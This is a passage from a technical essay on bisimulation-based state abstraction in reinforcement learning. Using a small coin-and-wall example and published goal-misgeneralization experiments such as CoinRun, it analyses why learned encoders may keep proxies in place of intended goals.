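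Li, Walsh and Littman described five types of abstraction. Only the type that preserves the best action alone would still group (1,1) with (1,0), because the other four also preserve some kind of value, and shaping has changed the values.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) combines the two ideas in the opposite direction, using a learned bisimulation metric to define the potential. The potential is a state's distance from a reference state under that metric, and the agent receives the resulting bonus to encourage exploration. The paper proves that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof does not cover the metric, and recomputing the distances with the bonus included could change them, as it does in the example.

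### Proxies that help to bring about the goal

The wall can matter even if the reward does not depend on it directly. Suppose the wind blows coins along the corridor and walls stop them. The agent may now wait once, for a reward of −0.2, before it takes or leaves. After the wait, there is a coin with probability 0.9 if there is a wall and 0.1 if there is not, whether or not there was one before. The reward for "take" still depends only on the coin.

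Before the agent has waited, (1,1) and (1,0) give the same immediate reward for each of taking, leaving and waiting. But waiting leads to a coin with probability 0.9 from one state and 0.1 from the other. After the wait, states with and without a coin are at distance 1. Matching the two distributions requires moving 0.8 of the probability between coin and no-coin states, so with γ = 0.9 the distance between (1,1) and (1,0) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Bisimulation therefore keeps the wall until the agent has waited, then discards it because it can no longer affect anything.

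If there is no coin yet, the agent needs to know whether it is beside a wall. Waiting beside a wall is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.61, so the agent should wait. Without a wall, waiting is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.11, so the agent should leave.

But neither the partition nor the distance between (1,1) and (1,0) shows whether the wall is a means to a coin or a source of reward. In the original task, the wall is a means to a coin. Before the wait, each of the four states is in its own group, and (1,1) and (1,0) are at distance 0.72. Both facts also hold in a different task where the agent cannot wait and "take" gives a reward of i + 0.72p, which makes the wall itself a source of reward.

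The shields in Shah and colleagues' gridworld were a means of this kind, so exact bisimulation has to keep them. The agent that collected too many shields needed to know about them, but it had learned the wrong use for them.

Such features are common in ordinary control problems. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CartPole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. An encoder that kept only the features needed to predict the reward could not distinguish a falling pole from one swinging back upright.

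### Proxies as evidence for something hidden

So far the agent has been able to see both features. Suppose instead that the coin is inside a closed box and the agent sees only whether there is a wall. The box contains a coin 90% of the time when there is a wall and 10% of the time when there isn't. If we treat what the agent sees as its state, the expected reward for taking is 0.9 with a wall and 0.1 without one. The distance between the two states is 0.8, so bisimulation keeps the wall feature.

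Frequencies now matter because they determine the expected rewards. If the wall indicated the coin correctly 99% of the time, the distance would be 0.98. If it did so half the time, the distance would be zero and the abstraction would drop the wall. Opening the box would also make the abstraction drop the wall, however reliable the wall is, because the agent could then see the coin. Whether a proxy survives can therefore depend on what the camera shows as much as on the reward.

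An agent that sees only part of the state can do better by remembering earlier observations. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, treat the agent's whole history of observations as its state. They group histories that lead to the same predictions about the future for every sequence of actions, and prove that histories in the same group are bisimilar.

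For example, suppose half of all boxes contain a coin and the agent sees two independent clues, each right 90% of the time, before it chooses. After two positive clues, the probability of a coin is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. After two negative clues, it is about 0.012. After one of each, in either order, it is 0.5. The histories "positive, negative" and "negative, positive" share a group even though the latest clue differs, because the partition keeps only the clues' effect on the probability of a coin.

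The method in that paper keeps more than this, because it predicts future observations as well as rewards. If the agent will see the wall again, keeping the wall in the representation helps predict those observations, even when the wall is irrelevant to the coin. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues also connect their groups to the variables that cause the rewards and observations. Those variables can be identified from data only if the agent's actions in training disturb every variable that might change later. The four-state example doesn't meet this condition, because "take" and "leave" don't affect the wall.

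### Causal ancestors of reward

Several papers describe the surviving features in causal terms. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second at the next step, and an arrow runs to the reward from each variable it depends on. The causal ancestors of reward are all the variables with a path of arrows to the reward. In the windy corridor, both the coin and the wall are causal ancestors.

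Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that keeping exactly the causal ancestors of the reward gives a bisimulation. Two states with the same ancestor values have the same rewards, because the reward depends on nothing else. Anything that affects an ancestor is also an ancestor, so the ancestors' next values depend only on their present values and the action. The two states therefore have the same chances of reaching each group. The other variables may behave differently in the two states, but they don't determine which group a state belongs to. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* gives the result in the same form.

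Zhang, McAllister and colleagues make the stronger claim that the features in a bisimulation partition "consist of (and only consist of)" the causal ancestors of reward. They base their claim of robustness to spurious correlations on this, and they also conclude that the representation will work for any new reward whose causal ancestors are all ancestors of the original reward. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) repeats the claim that only causal ancestors survive. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the set of ancestors equivalent to bisimulation, which they describe as the minimal abstraction that preserves optimal values.

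The variations on the four-state example put the claim to the test.

| Version of the example | Is the wall a causal ancestor of reward? | What exact bisimulation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "Take" pays i | no | coin |
| "Take" pays p | yes | wall |
| "Take" pays i, with shaping by 0.5p | yes | coin and wall |
| Walls stop coins, before the wait | yes | coin and wall |
| The coin is hidden | no | wall |
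| "Take" pays i + p | yes | only the sum i + p |

The claim holds in the first four rows, but only the first row gives the protection a designer would want. If the training reward depends on the wall, the coin is the spurious feature, and the representation is robust to changes in the coin. Which features affect reward depends on the task. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the sun is a causal ancestor of reward when a robot has to move a blue block to its goal only in sunny weather, but not when it has to move a green block in any weather.

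In the row with the hidden coin, the wall survives although it causes nothing. Both Zhang, McAllister and colleagues and Zhang, Lyle and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each observation can come from only one underlying state. A closed box violates this assumption because it can look the same with or without a coin inside.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove their theorem for a family of environments that differ only in variables that are not ancestors of reward. This excludes some of the changes that matter most for proxies. If the wind drops in the corridor, walls no longer collect coins, and a policy that learned to wait beside them loses 0.2 each time. The wall was a causal ancestor of reward in training, so guarantees about spurious correlations don't apply to it.

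Another assumption is that the variables at the next step are independent of each other given the current state and action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for variables describing an object's rotation, although their method still learned accurate dynamics. It also fails if a level generator samples the positions of the coin and the wall jointly. That failure doesn't affect the partition in the four-state example, where everything depends on the coin alone.

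The theorem also assumes that the causal graph is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues train a network to predict the reward with and without each variable. They count a variable as a cause of reward if hiding it worsens the prediction by more than a threshold. They measure the change as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two predicted probabilities. Suppose the agent always takes in the four-state example, and the coin and wall agree 99% of the time. Hiding the wall doesn't worsen the prediction. Hiding the coin worsens it by only about 0.056, because the wall predicts the coin so well, whereas the change would be about 0.69 if the two features were independent. With a threshold of 0.1, neither feature would count as a cause of the reward. If the two features always agreed, hiding the coin wouldn't worsen the prediction at all. The estimated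 causal graph therefore depends on how often states occur, which the exact relation ignores.

### Partitions coarser than the ancestor set

The last row of the table shows a different gap in the claim. Keeping all the causal ancestors gives a bisimulation, but so does keeping every state separate, and neither fact shows that the coarsest bisimulation keeps every ancestor. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues try to close the gap with a two-part proof. The first part shows that changing a variable outside the ancestor set produces a state at distance zero from the original. The second shows only that changing an ancestor can produce a positive distance, which is too weak for the conclusion because some changes to an ancestor may have no effect.

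For example, if a driver pays a fixed fine for passing a camera at more than 50 km/h, speed is a causal ancestor of the fine. But 60 and 70 km/h lead to the same fine, so the coarsest partition merges those two speeds if speed affects nothing else.

Two ancestors can also be interchangeable. When "take" gives a reward of i + p, the rewards in (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Keeping both ancestors gives four groups, but the coarsest partition has only three because (1,0) and (0,1) are bisimilar. The coin and the wall both affect the reward, but in the merged group the representation shows only that exactly one of them is present.

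This undermines the claim about new rewards. Suppose the designers notice their mistake and switch to a reward that pays i, with the charge of 0.5 for taking. The coin was a causal ancestor of the old reward, so according to Zhang, McAllister and colleagues the old representation should suffice. But the agent should now take in (1,0) and leave in (0,1), and it cannot tell these states apart. Whichever action it chooses for the group, it gets 0.5 less than it could have in one of the two states.

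Zhang, McAllister and colleagues found that an encoder trained on a simulated walking task also worked for standing and running without further training. This gives the theorem limited support, because a learned encoder may keep more information than the coarsest partition requires and the three tasks are closely related. The i + p reward is a harder test because it merges a coin without a wall and a wall without a coin, the only two states in the example that separate the coin from the wall.

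## Why rewards that agree in training give the same abstraction

When all four combinations of coin and wall exist, exact bisimulation can use the rewards in (1,0) and (0,1) to tell the two features apart. But if the coin and the wall never occur separately in training, a reward for the coin equals a reward for the wall at every step, so bisimulation builds the same abstraction from either.

### The agreement result

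Let K be the set of states in the training support. Suppose the support includes every action in each of these states, and no action leads out of K. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, that agree on every action in every state of K but may differ outside K. Then R₁ and R₂ have the same bisimulation relations and the same bisimulation metric on K.

To prove this for the relation, we can take any grouping of the states of K and check the two conditions. The first depends only on rewards in K, where R₁ and R₂ agree. The second depends only on the probabilities of reaching each group, which the reward function doesn't affect. A grouping therefore satisfies both conditions under R₁ if and only if it does under R₂, so the coarsest grouping that satisfies them is the same for both reward functions.

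For the metric, let F₁ and F₂ be the operations that turn a candidate distance d into the right-hand side of the metric's equation, using the rewards R₁ and R₂ respectively. For two states s and t in K, the right-hand side contains only the rewards in s and t and the distances between their possible next states. The rewards agree on K and those next states are all in K, so F₁ and F₂ are the same operation on K. This operation is a contraction, so it has only one fixed point, and both metrics must equal it on K.

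In the corridor, the coin was always in the cell beside the wall. If the designers had given the reward of 10 for reaching the wall instead of for taking the coin, every distance in the table would have been the same.

The proof also works for on-policy bisimulation. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong write its metric as

d_π(s, t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ W₁(d_π)(P^π(s), P^π(t)),

where r^π(s) is the expected reward in s under the policy π, and P^π(s) is the distribution of next states. In this version, the support needs to include only the actions that π takes.

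If K is not closed, the training data may not even determine the distance between two visited states. Suppose door A leads to a coin without a wall, door B leads to an empty room, and every recording stops as soon as the agent opens a door. Opening a door earns nothing, so a reward for the coin and a reward for the wall agree on everything recorded. But with γ = 0.9, the distance between the states in front of the two doors is 0.9 under the coin reward and 0 under the wall reward.

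The result requires R₁ and R₂ to agree on individual rewards, which is stricter than requiring them to agree on the best policy. A representation can therefore still learn from a level that Abdel Sadek and colleagues would call non-distinguishing. For example, if the coin is in cell 3 of the corridor, the reward arrives in a cell with no wall beside it, so bisimulation can separate the coin from the wall.

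Two reward functions can also give the same metric even when they disagree. The metric uses only absolute differences in reward, so R and −R give the same distances everywhere. An abstraction built for an agent that seeks coins would work just as well for one that avoids them.

### Rewards that nearly agree

Now suppose that R₁ and R₂ differ by at most δ for every action in every state of K. Their metrics d₁ and d₂ then differ by at most

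2δ/(1 − γ)

on any pair of states in K.

Let D be the largest difference between d₁ and d₂. Replacing R₁ with R₂ changes the rewards in s and t by at most δ each, so their difference changes by at most 2δ. As in the contraction argument, the Wasserstein distance changes by at most D, and taking the maximum over actions can't enlarge the change. Therefore D ≤ 2δ + γD, which rearranges to the bound.

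If the coin in the corridor earned 10.05 instead of 10, δ would be 0.05 and, with γ = 0.9, the bound would be 1. The largest actual change in distance is 0.095, from 19 to 19.095. Other changes in reward can reach the bound. Suppose two states each lead only to themselves and earn 0 at every step. If one instead earns 0.05 per step and the other −0.05, the distance between them rises from 0 to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

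Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove this bound for the on-policy metric, where δ is the error of a learned reward model. They add one term for errors in the predicted next states and another for the encoder's failure to match the distances it is trained on. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) divides the error into the same three parts for a related family of metrics. The same algebra applies when δ is the gap between the rewards for two candidate goals rather than the error of a reward model.

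Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also observe that an encoder trained on the rewards the agent received has no reward-modelling error on the observed states, apart from sampling noise. A reward model can also supply distances for states whose true reward is unknown, but a perfect fit in training doesn't make those distances correct.

For the bound to hold, δ must be at least as large as the difference between the two rewards in every state in K, however rare. If the coin and the wall are separated in only one training state in a million, δ is still the full reward difference in that state.

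### Encoders that fit equally well

In the four-state example, suppose training includes only (1,1), with both coin and wall, and (0,0), with neither. Every action ends the episode, so these two states and the end state form a closed set. Taking gives a reward of 1 in (1,1) and 0 in (0,0), whether the reward is i or p, so the two states are at distance 1 under both reward functions.

An encoder with one output can match this distance exactly by reading the coin, φ(s) = i, or the wall, φ(s) = p. It can also do so by outputting 1 only when both are present, or whenever at least one is.

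| State | Occurs in training? | Reads the coin | Reads the wall | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four encoders have zero training error and divide the states into two groups. They differ only in how they group the separating states. The encoder that reads the coin groups (1,0) with (1,1), while the encoder that reads the wall groups it with (0,0). If taking the coin carries a penalty of 0.5, a policy trained on the first encoder takes the coin in (1,0), and a policy trained on the second leaves it.

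An encoder can also fall between these cases. The average (i + p)/2 fits the training data perfectly and places both separating states halfway between the two groups. Likewise, a reward of wi + (1 − w)p for taking agrees with the training data for any number w. With w = 5, the reward for taking is 5 for a coin without a wall and −4 for a wall without a coin.

The reward function in the simulator's code may well give a reward for a coin without a wall. Partition refinement run on that code, with all four states listed, would group the states by the coin. A learned encoder has only the rewards the agent received, and the agent never entered (1,0). The encoder's architecture, starting weights and training details therefore determine where it places that state, because bisimulation leaves its place undetermined.

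### Bisimulation restricted to the training distribution

The appendix to *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that fits this situation. Here, d stands for a probability distribution over states, such as that of the training data. A relation is a d-restricted bisimulation relation if the two conditions hold for all states with d(s) > 0. It places no requirement on other states, because the data contain no information about them.

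Efroni and colleagues use the definition to show that if the reward is zero everywhere in the support of d, a single group containing all states is valid. The reasoning is the same as for a constant reward, but the result holds even if the reward is nonzero outside the support.

In the four-state example, let d give probability ½ each to (1,1) and (0,0). There are 15 ways to group the four states, and 10 of them put (1,1) and (0,0) in different groups. All 10 are valid restricted relations. The four coarsest have two groups each, and each matches one encoder in the table.

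Dean and Givan's theorem guarantees a unique coarsest grouping for ordinary bisimulation, but not for the restricted relation. If we combine two ordinary bisimulations by merging states that either one links, the result is still a bisimulation. Here, the coin grouping links (1,1) with (1,0), and the wall grouping links (1,0) with (0,0), so combining them would merge (1,1) with (0,0), whose rewards differ. We therefore have to choose one grouping, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

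### Other encoders trained on the same reward

Methods other than bisimulation have the same problem. Suppose two teams train the same agent on the same levels with the same random seed, but one rewards it for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the wall. As long as the agent never reaches a state where the two rewards differ, both runs receive the same observations and rewards, so they make the same updates, choose the same actions, and end with identical encoders and policies. If the coin and the wall are later in different places, at most one team can get the behavior it wants.

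The argument covers any method whose only information about the goal is the training reward, but the methods differ in what they do with the ambiguity. An example is Task Informed Abstractions, which Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, designed to separate features correlated with reward from distractors. It trains two models of the environment side by side:

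- The task model has to predict the reward from its features, s⁺.
- The distractor model has features s⁻ that should contain no information about the reward. A separate predictor tries to recover the reward from s⁻, and the training procedure changes s⁻ to make that predictor fail.

The two models reconstruct each image together, and a learned mask sets how much each model contributes to each pixel. The distractor model must also reconstruct the image alone, which discourages it from encoding nothing. The policy uses only s⁺.

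If coin and wall always occur together, either one predicts the reward perfectly. The training procedure pushes both out of s⁻, but the image still has to show them, so both should end up in s⁺. Bisimulation needs only one of them, whereas this method tends to keep both. The policy then has information about the coin, but the reward still doesn't indicate whether to pursue the coin or the wall.

The method also keeps a proxy that exact bisimulation would discard. If all four states occur but the wall agrees with the coin 99% of the time, exact bisimulation drops the wall. But if half the states have a coin, the wall carries about 0.92 of a possible 1 bit of information about the reward for taking. A rule that allows no information about the reward in s⁻ must therefore exclude the wall from s⁻.

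Fu and colleagues tested their method on scenes with a blue block, a red goal and several moving distractor blocks. Their task model isolated the block and the goal, while Dreamer, the model-based agent they built on, often mistook a yellow distractor for the blue block. Their distractor model predicted reward about as badly as guessing the average. But these distractors carried no information about the reward, so the tests don't show what happens to a proxy. Fu and colleagues also warn that the distractor model can take over the reconstruction, especially early in training when rewards are sparse and noisy, and leave the task model without features the policy needs.

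The separation also depended on the training images. Agents trained with one set of natural videos in the background handled different videos easily, but those trained with random noise did worse when natural videos replaced it.

### Experiments with ambiguous rewards

Langosco and colleagues tested what agents learn when the reward does not determine the goal. They trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method that trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the value of each state. They did not use bisimulation to train any of the agents. Unless otherwise stated, each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels.

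In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else earns 0. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level beside a wall, but in the test levels it was in a random accessible place. The agent still dealt with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

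An agent that ignores coins will sometimes touch one by accident, so the researchers estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end missed the coin and reached the end less often than estimated for an invisible coin, which suggests that the coin still had some influence on its behaviour.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably in the test, and higher shares helped further. These levels included separating states, where the coin earned 10 without a wall and reaching the end of the level earned nothing.

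The share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent this failure varies between tasks. In three gridworlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training kept producing agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. They also note that if no level available before deployment is distinguishing, preventing the failure may require other assumptions.

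Langosco and colleagues obtained similar failures in three other tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys, reward only for opening chests | twice as many keys as chests | went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest |

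The 89% excludes trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

The agreement result applies most directly to the maze with a line, because a reward for yellow objects and a reward for diagonal lines are the same in training. It does not apply to keys and chests, because the agent was rewarded in training for opening a chest and not for picking up a key, so the data distinguished the two rewards. Exact bisimulation would still have to keep the keys, since the agent needs them to open chests.

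In another version of the cheese maze, the researchers placed the cheese randomly within a region of the upper right corner. Larger regions led to better behaviour when the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. The data ruled out a reward for reaching the exact corner, but the agent could still use a rough location as a guide.

The CoinRun agent's actor behaved as if its goal was to move right, but its critic learned a different proxy, which was being at the wall at the end of the level. Using 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned much higher values to the end of a level than to other places, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on through it to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's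 estimate was highest just before the wall.

The actor and critic shared the convolutional network that processed the images, so a single encoder supported two different proxies, each learned from the same reward. Knowing which features an encoder keeps is therefore not enough to infer the agent's goal.

The agreement result shows only that a bisimulation objective would add no information about whether the reward was for the coin or the wall. These experiments don't show which feature an encoder trained with bisimulation would keep in CoinRun.

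### Minimality as a tiebreaker

Bisimulation looks for the coarsest grouping, which omits unnecessary details such as a cloud. But this doesn't rule out a proxy such as a wall that always accompanies the coin, because an encoder needs only one of the two. Keeping either one produces two groups, so counting groups can't determine which one to keep.

We could instead measure how much information it takes to describe the encoder. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model supervised learning as a search for the shortest two-part description of the data, where the first part describes a rule and the second describes what the rule fails to predict. A complex feature replaces a simple shortcut only when it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched features in the same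 order as the shortest descriptions did.

Suppose it takes 1,000 more bits to describe how to recognise a coin than how to recognise a wall. If the wall predicts the reward correctly 99% of the time, correcting the errors takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the coin gives the shorter total description after about 12,400 examples. If the wall always predicts the reward correctly, there are no errors to correct, and the wall gives the shorter description however many examples there are. If the coin were easier to describe, the same reasoning would favour the coin. According to Marty and colleagues, training favours the shorter description, whether or not it uses the feature that the designers intended.

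Minimality can even make the problem worse, because if the encoder has discarded the coin, a policy cannot switch from the wall to the coin when better rewards become available.

### Simplicity as a tiebreaker

The rule "get the coin" is simple only for someone who already recognises coins. This weakens another reply, that neural networks tend to learn simple features and so might learn this rule before a more roundabout one. A network starts from pixels, and a coin may be harder to pick out of an image than a wall or a direction of movement. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or because the agent meets them more often.

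*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses "predictivity" for the share of examples in which a feature gives the correct label, and "availability" for how easily a model can extract and use the feature. In the four-state example with only (1,1) and (0,0), the coin and the wall both have a predictivity of 1, so only availability can favour one over the other.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how strong the preference for simple features can be. Each image in one of its tests combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network tested relied entirely on the digit, although the photographs could also be learned: a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Designers who wanted a vehicle classifier would have ended up with a digit classifier.

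*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result by finding networks that do use the photographs. To find them, it analyses a network's spectrum and treats the top ranks as the most important features. It reports that larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and combining several networks had all failed to make the original models use the photographs. The preference for the digit is therefore not inevitable, but changing it took a deliberate intervention unrelated to the labels.

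Simplicity may also not determine which feature an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the yellow-line experiment in a simpler maze and trained over 1,000 agents. In one set of 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When offered a green line instead of the red one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

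An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line. When agents chose between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, roughly half preferred each. An agent's preference between those lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of which grid to use.

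They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one, a highly capable agent, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers caution that the simplified maze may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape.

Since networks prefer available features, a designer could try making the coin large and bright. This might work, but the designer would have to know what a particular network detects easily. *Sometimes less is more* acknowledges that availability is hard to define mathematically, and researchers have used several measures of it. The line in the maze had a single colour to a person, but the agents could detect it through either of two channels, and the random seed helped determine which one they used.

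## How a learned encoder chooses between features

Exact bisimulation drops the wall as long as the states (1,0) and (0,1) exist, however rarely they occur. A neural network instead learns from samples by reducing its average error, so rare states have little influence on it. The agent collects those samples itself, so its current policy affects which differences between states appear in the data.

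### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues call their method Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It trains an encoder φ so that the distance between two encoded observations matches the bisimulation distance between the underlying states. The agent keeps a replay buffer, which stores up to a million of its past steps, and repeats this cycle:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into a vector z of 50 numbers, and the policy chooses an action from z alone.
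2. The agent stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in the buffer.
3. It draws 128 stored steps at random and matches them with a shuffled copy of the same batch, which gives 128 random pairs (i, j).
4. It updates the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards the agent for earning a high return and for keeping its actions somewhat random.
5. It updates the encoder on the 128 pairs.
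6. It updates a dynamics model P̂, which predicts the next encoding from the current encoding and the action.

The encoder's loss for one pair is

J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(z̄ⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

The first term is the distance between the two encodings, summed over their coordinates. The other two terms form the target, which is the difference between the rewards the agent received plus the discounted distance between the predicted next encodings. A bar marks an encoding that the update treats as fixed, so the update adjusts only the first term to bring it closer to the target.

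Suppose the agent chooses the action "take" in state (1,1) and in state (0,0). The rewards are 1 and 0 and both episodes end, so the target distance between the two encodings is 1. If they are 0.4 apart, the loss is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and the update pushes them further apart.

The dynamics model outputs a Gaussian distribution, described by a mean and a spread. The loss uses W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, because it can be computed for two Gaussians without solving a transport problem. Its square is the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the spreads. But a Gaussian has a single peak, so it can only approximate a future in which the coin either appears or doesn't. Echchahed and Castro count the Gaussian assumption among DBC's weaknesses.

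The target also depends on the encoder's current features. Suppose one step leads to (1,0) and another to (0,0), and neither earns a reward yet. If the agent will choose "take" in both states, the earlier states should be 0.99 apart, since DBC uses γ = 0.99. An encoder that reads only the wall encodes (1,0) and (0,0) identically, so the target for the earlier states is 0. The rewards for these steps don't correct this error. Evidence against using the wall comes only from the last step, and a mistake there spreads backwards to earlier steps.

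The critic's and dynamics model's losses also train the encoder, but the actor's loss does not. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after action a in state s. The dynamics model's loss would be zero if the encoder mapped everything to one point. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) examined the published code of several such methods and found that DBC also trains its encoder to predict the reward. These three losses and the bisimulation loss all depend on the same stored steps, and all but the dynamics loss use the training reward.

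### Two later versions: MICo and RevBis

*MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) uses pairs of sampled steps instead of the dynamics model. The target is the difference in reward between the two steps plus the discounted distance between the two next states. On average, this pairs the possible next states at random, whereas the Wasserstein distance uses the pairing with the smallest average distance.

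A state with an uncertain future therefore has a positive distance from itself. In an example from the paper, state x gives a reward of 1 and then either repeats or leads to a dead end y, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, x is about 1.82 from y and 1.06 from itself. The method accounts for this by computing each distance from the lengths of the two encodings and the angle between them. For x and y, the part of the distance that the angle represents is about 1.29. The difference between their values is larger, at 1.8, so the guarantee about values doesn't hold for the angular part alone.

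Castro and colleagues add this loss, weighted by α, to the agent's ordinary value loss, weighted by 1 − α. They used α = 0.5 for some agents, 0.01 for others and 0.00001 with soft actor-critic. The metric's influence on the choice of features may therefore vary a great deal between agents.

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the metric compares rewards. In its example, two states each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the action that earns the 1 differs between them. On-policy bisimulation compares the average rewards, which are both ½, and assigns the states a distance of zero. The revised metric, RevBis, instead averages the absolute difference between sampled rewards, which is ½, so it separates the states. However, the reward term is also ½ when RevBis compares either state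 with itself, so part of the distance reflects randomness in the policy.

RevBis also compares state-action pairs. A second network combines the encoding of a state with an action, and the loss applies to the distance between two of these combinations. The reward difference has weight 1 − c and the next-state term has weight c, where c changes during training. In nine simulated control tasks, adding the original MICo loss to a standard agent made it worse in seven, while adding the revised version improved it in eight. The experiments used three random seeds per task and measured returns, not which features the encoders kept.

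### The weight of rare separating states

Suppose the agent always takes, and a share ε of its sampled states are separating states, split equally between (1,0) and (0,1). The rest are split equally between (1,1) and (0,0). The distance between two states should be 1 if only one of them has a coin, and 0 otherwise.

An encoder that reads only the wall gets the distance wrong when exactly one state in the pair is a separating state. It puts (1,1) and (1,0) at distance 1 instead of 0, and (1,0) and (0,0) at distance 0 instead of 1. It makes no error on (1,0) and (0,1), which differ in both features. Each error has a squared loss of 1, so the expected loss is the probability that exactly one of two independent draws is a separating state, which is 2ε(1 − ε).

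| Share of separating states, ε | Expected loss of the wall encoder | Batches of 128 with no separating state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | almost none |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 88% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 99% |

An encoder that maps all states to one point has a loss of 0.5. At ε = 0.01, reading the wall removes 96% of that loss, and removing the other 4% requires distinguishing the coin from the wall.

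A small loss can still guide training if nothing interferes. Consider an encoder that outputs (1 − w)p + wi, so that it reads the wall at w = 0 and the coin at w = 1. The loss falls all the way from w = 0 to w = 1, so training can move from the wall to the coin without the loss rising. But at w = 0 the loss falls at a rate of only 4ε(1 − ε), or about 0.04, compared with 0.98 when an encoder with a constant output starts to read the wall. The gradient toward the coin is thus about 25 times weaker than the gradient that led the encoder to the wall.

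Noise can hide a signal this weak. If the reward sensor is wrong in 10% of attempts, an encoder that reads the coin perfectly has a loss of 0.18, and the wall encoder has a loss of about 0.193. The coin encoder's average advantage has shrunk to about 0.013, while the loss on a batch of 128 pairs varies by several hundredths from one batch to the next. Training can average out this noise only if it runs long enough.

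Limited capacity can reverse the preference. Suppose the network always recognises a wall but misjudges whether there is a coin in 2% of images. Reading the coin then gives a loss of 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039, twice the loss for reading the wall. The wall remains the better choice as long as the network misjudges coins more often than predicting them from the wall gives the wrong answer. An encoder that used more of its capacity on coins might do better, but training on this loss does little to encourage that.

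In longer tasks, large distances elsewhere can also dominate the average. If most of the error comes from pairs of states that are 20 apart, a mistake of 1 on a rare pair has very little effect. Castro and colleagues found that large distances tended to overwhelm training under a squared loss, so they switched to the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors.

All of this depends on how training samples the states. If designers sample the separating states more often, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1, the wall encoder's loss increases ninefold.

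### How the policy changes the distances

So far the agent has always taken, so the data include the reward for taking in every state. DBC and MICo use on-policy bisimulation, which compares states by their average rewards and transitions under a policy π. An action the policy never takes has zero weight in these averages, so its consequences don't affect the comparison.

Castro presents this as an advantage, because the ordinary metric can be dominated by actions that no sensible agent would take. He also proves a matching bound on values, |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d_π(s, t). But this bound does not apply to the optimal values or ensure that two states at distance zero need the same action.

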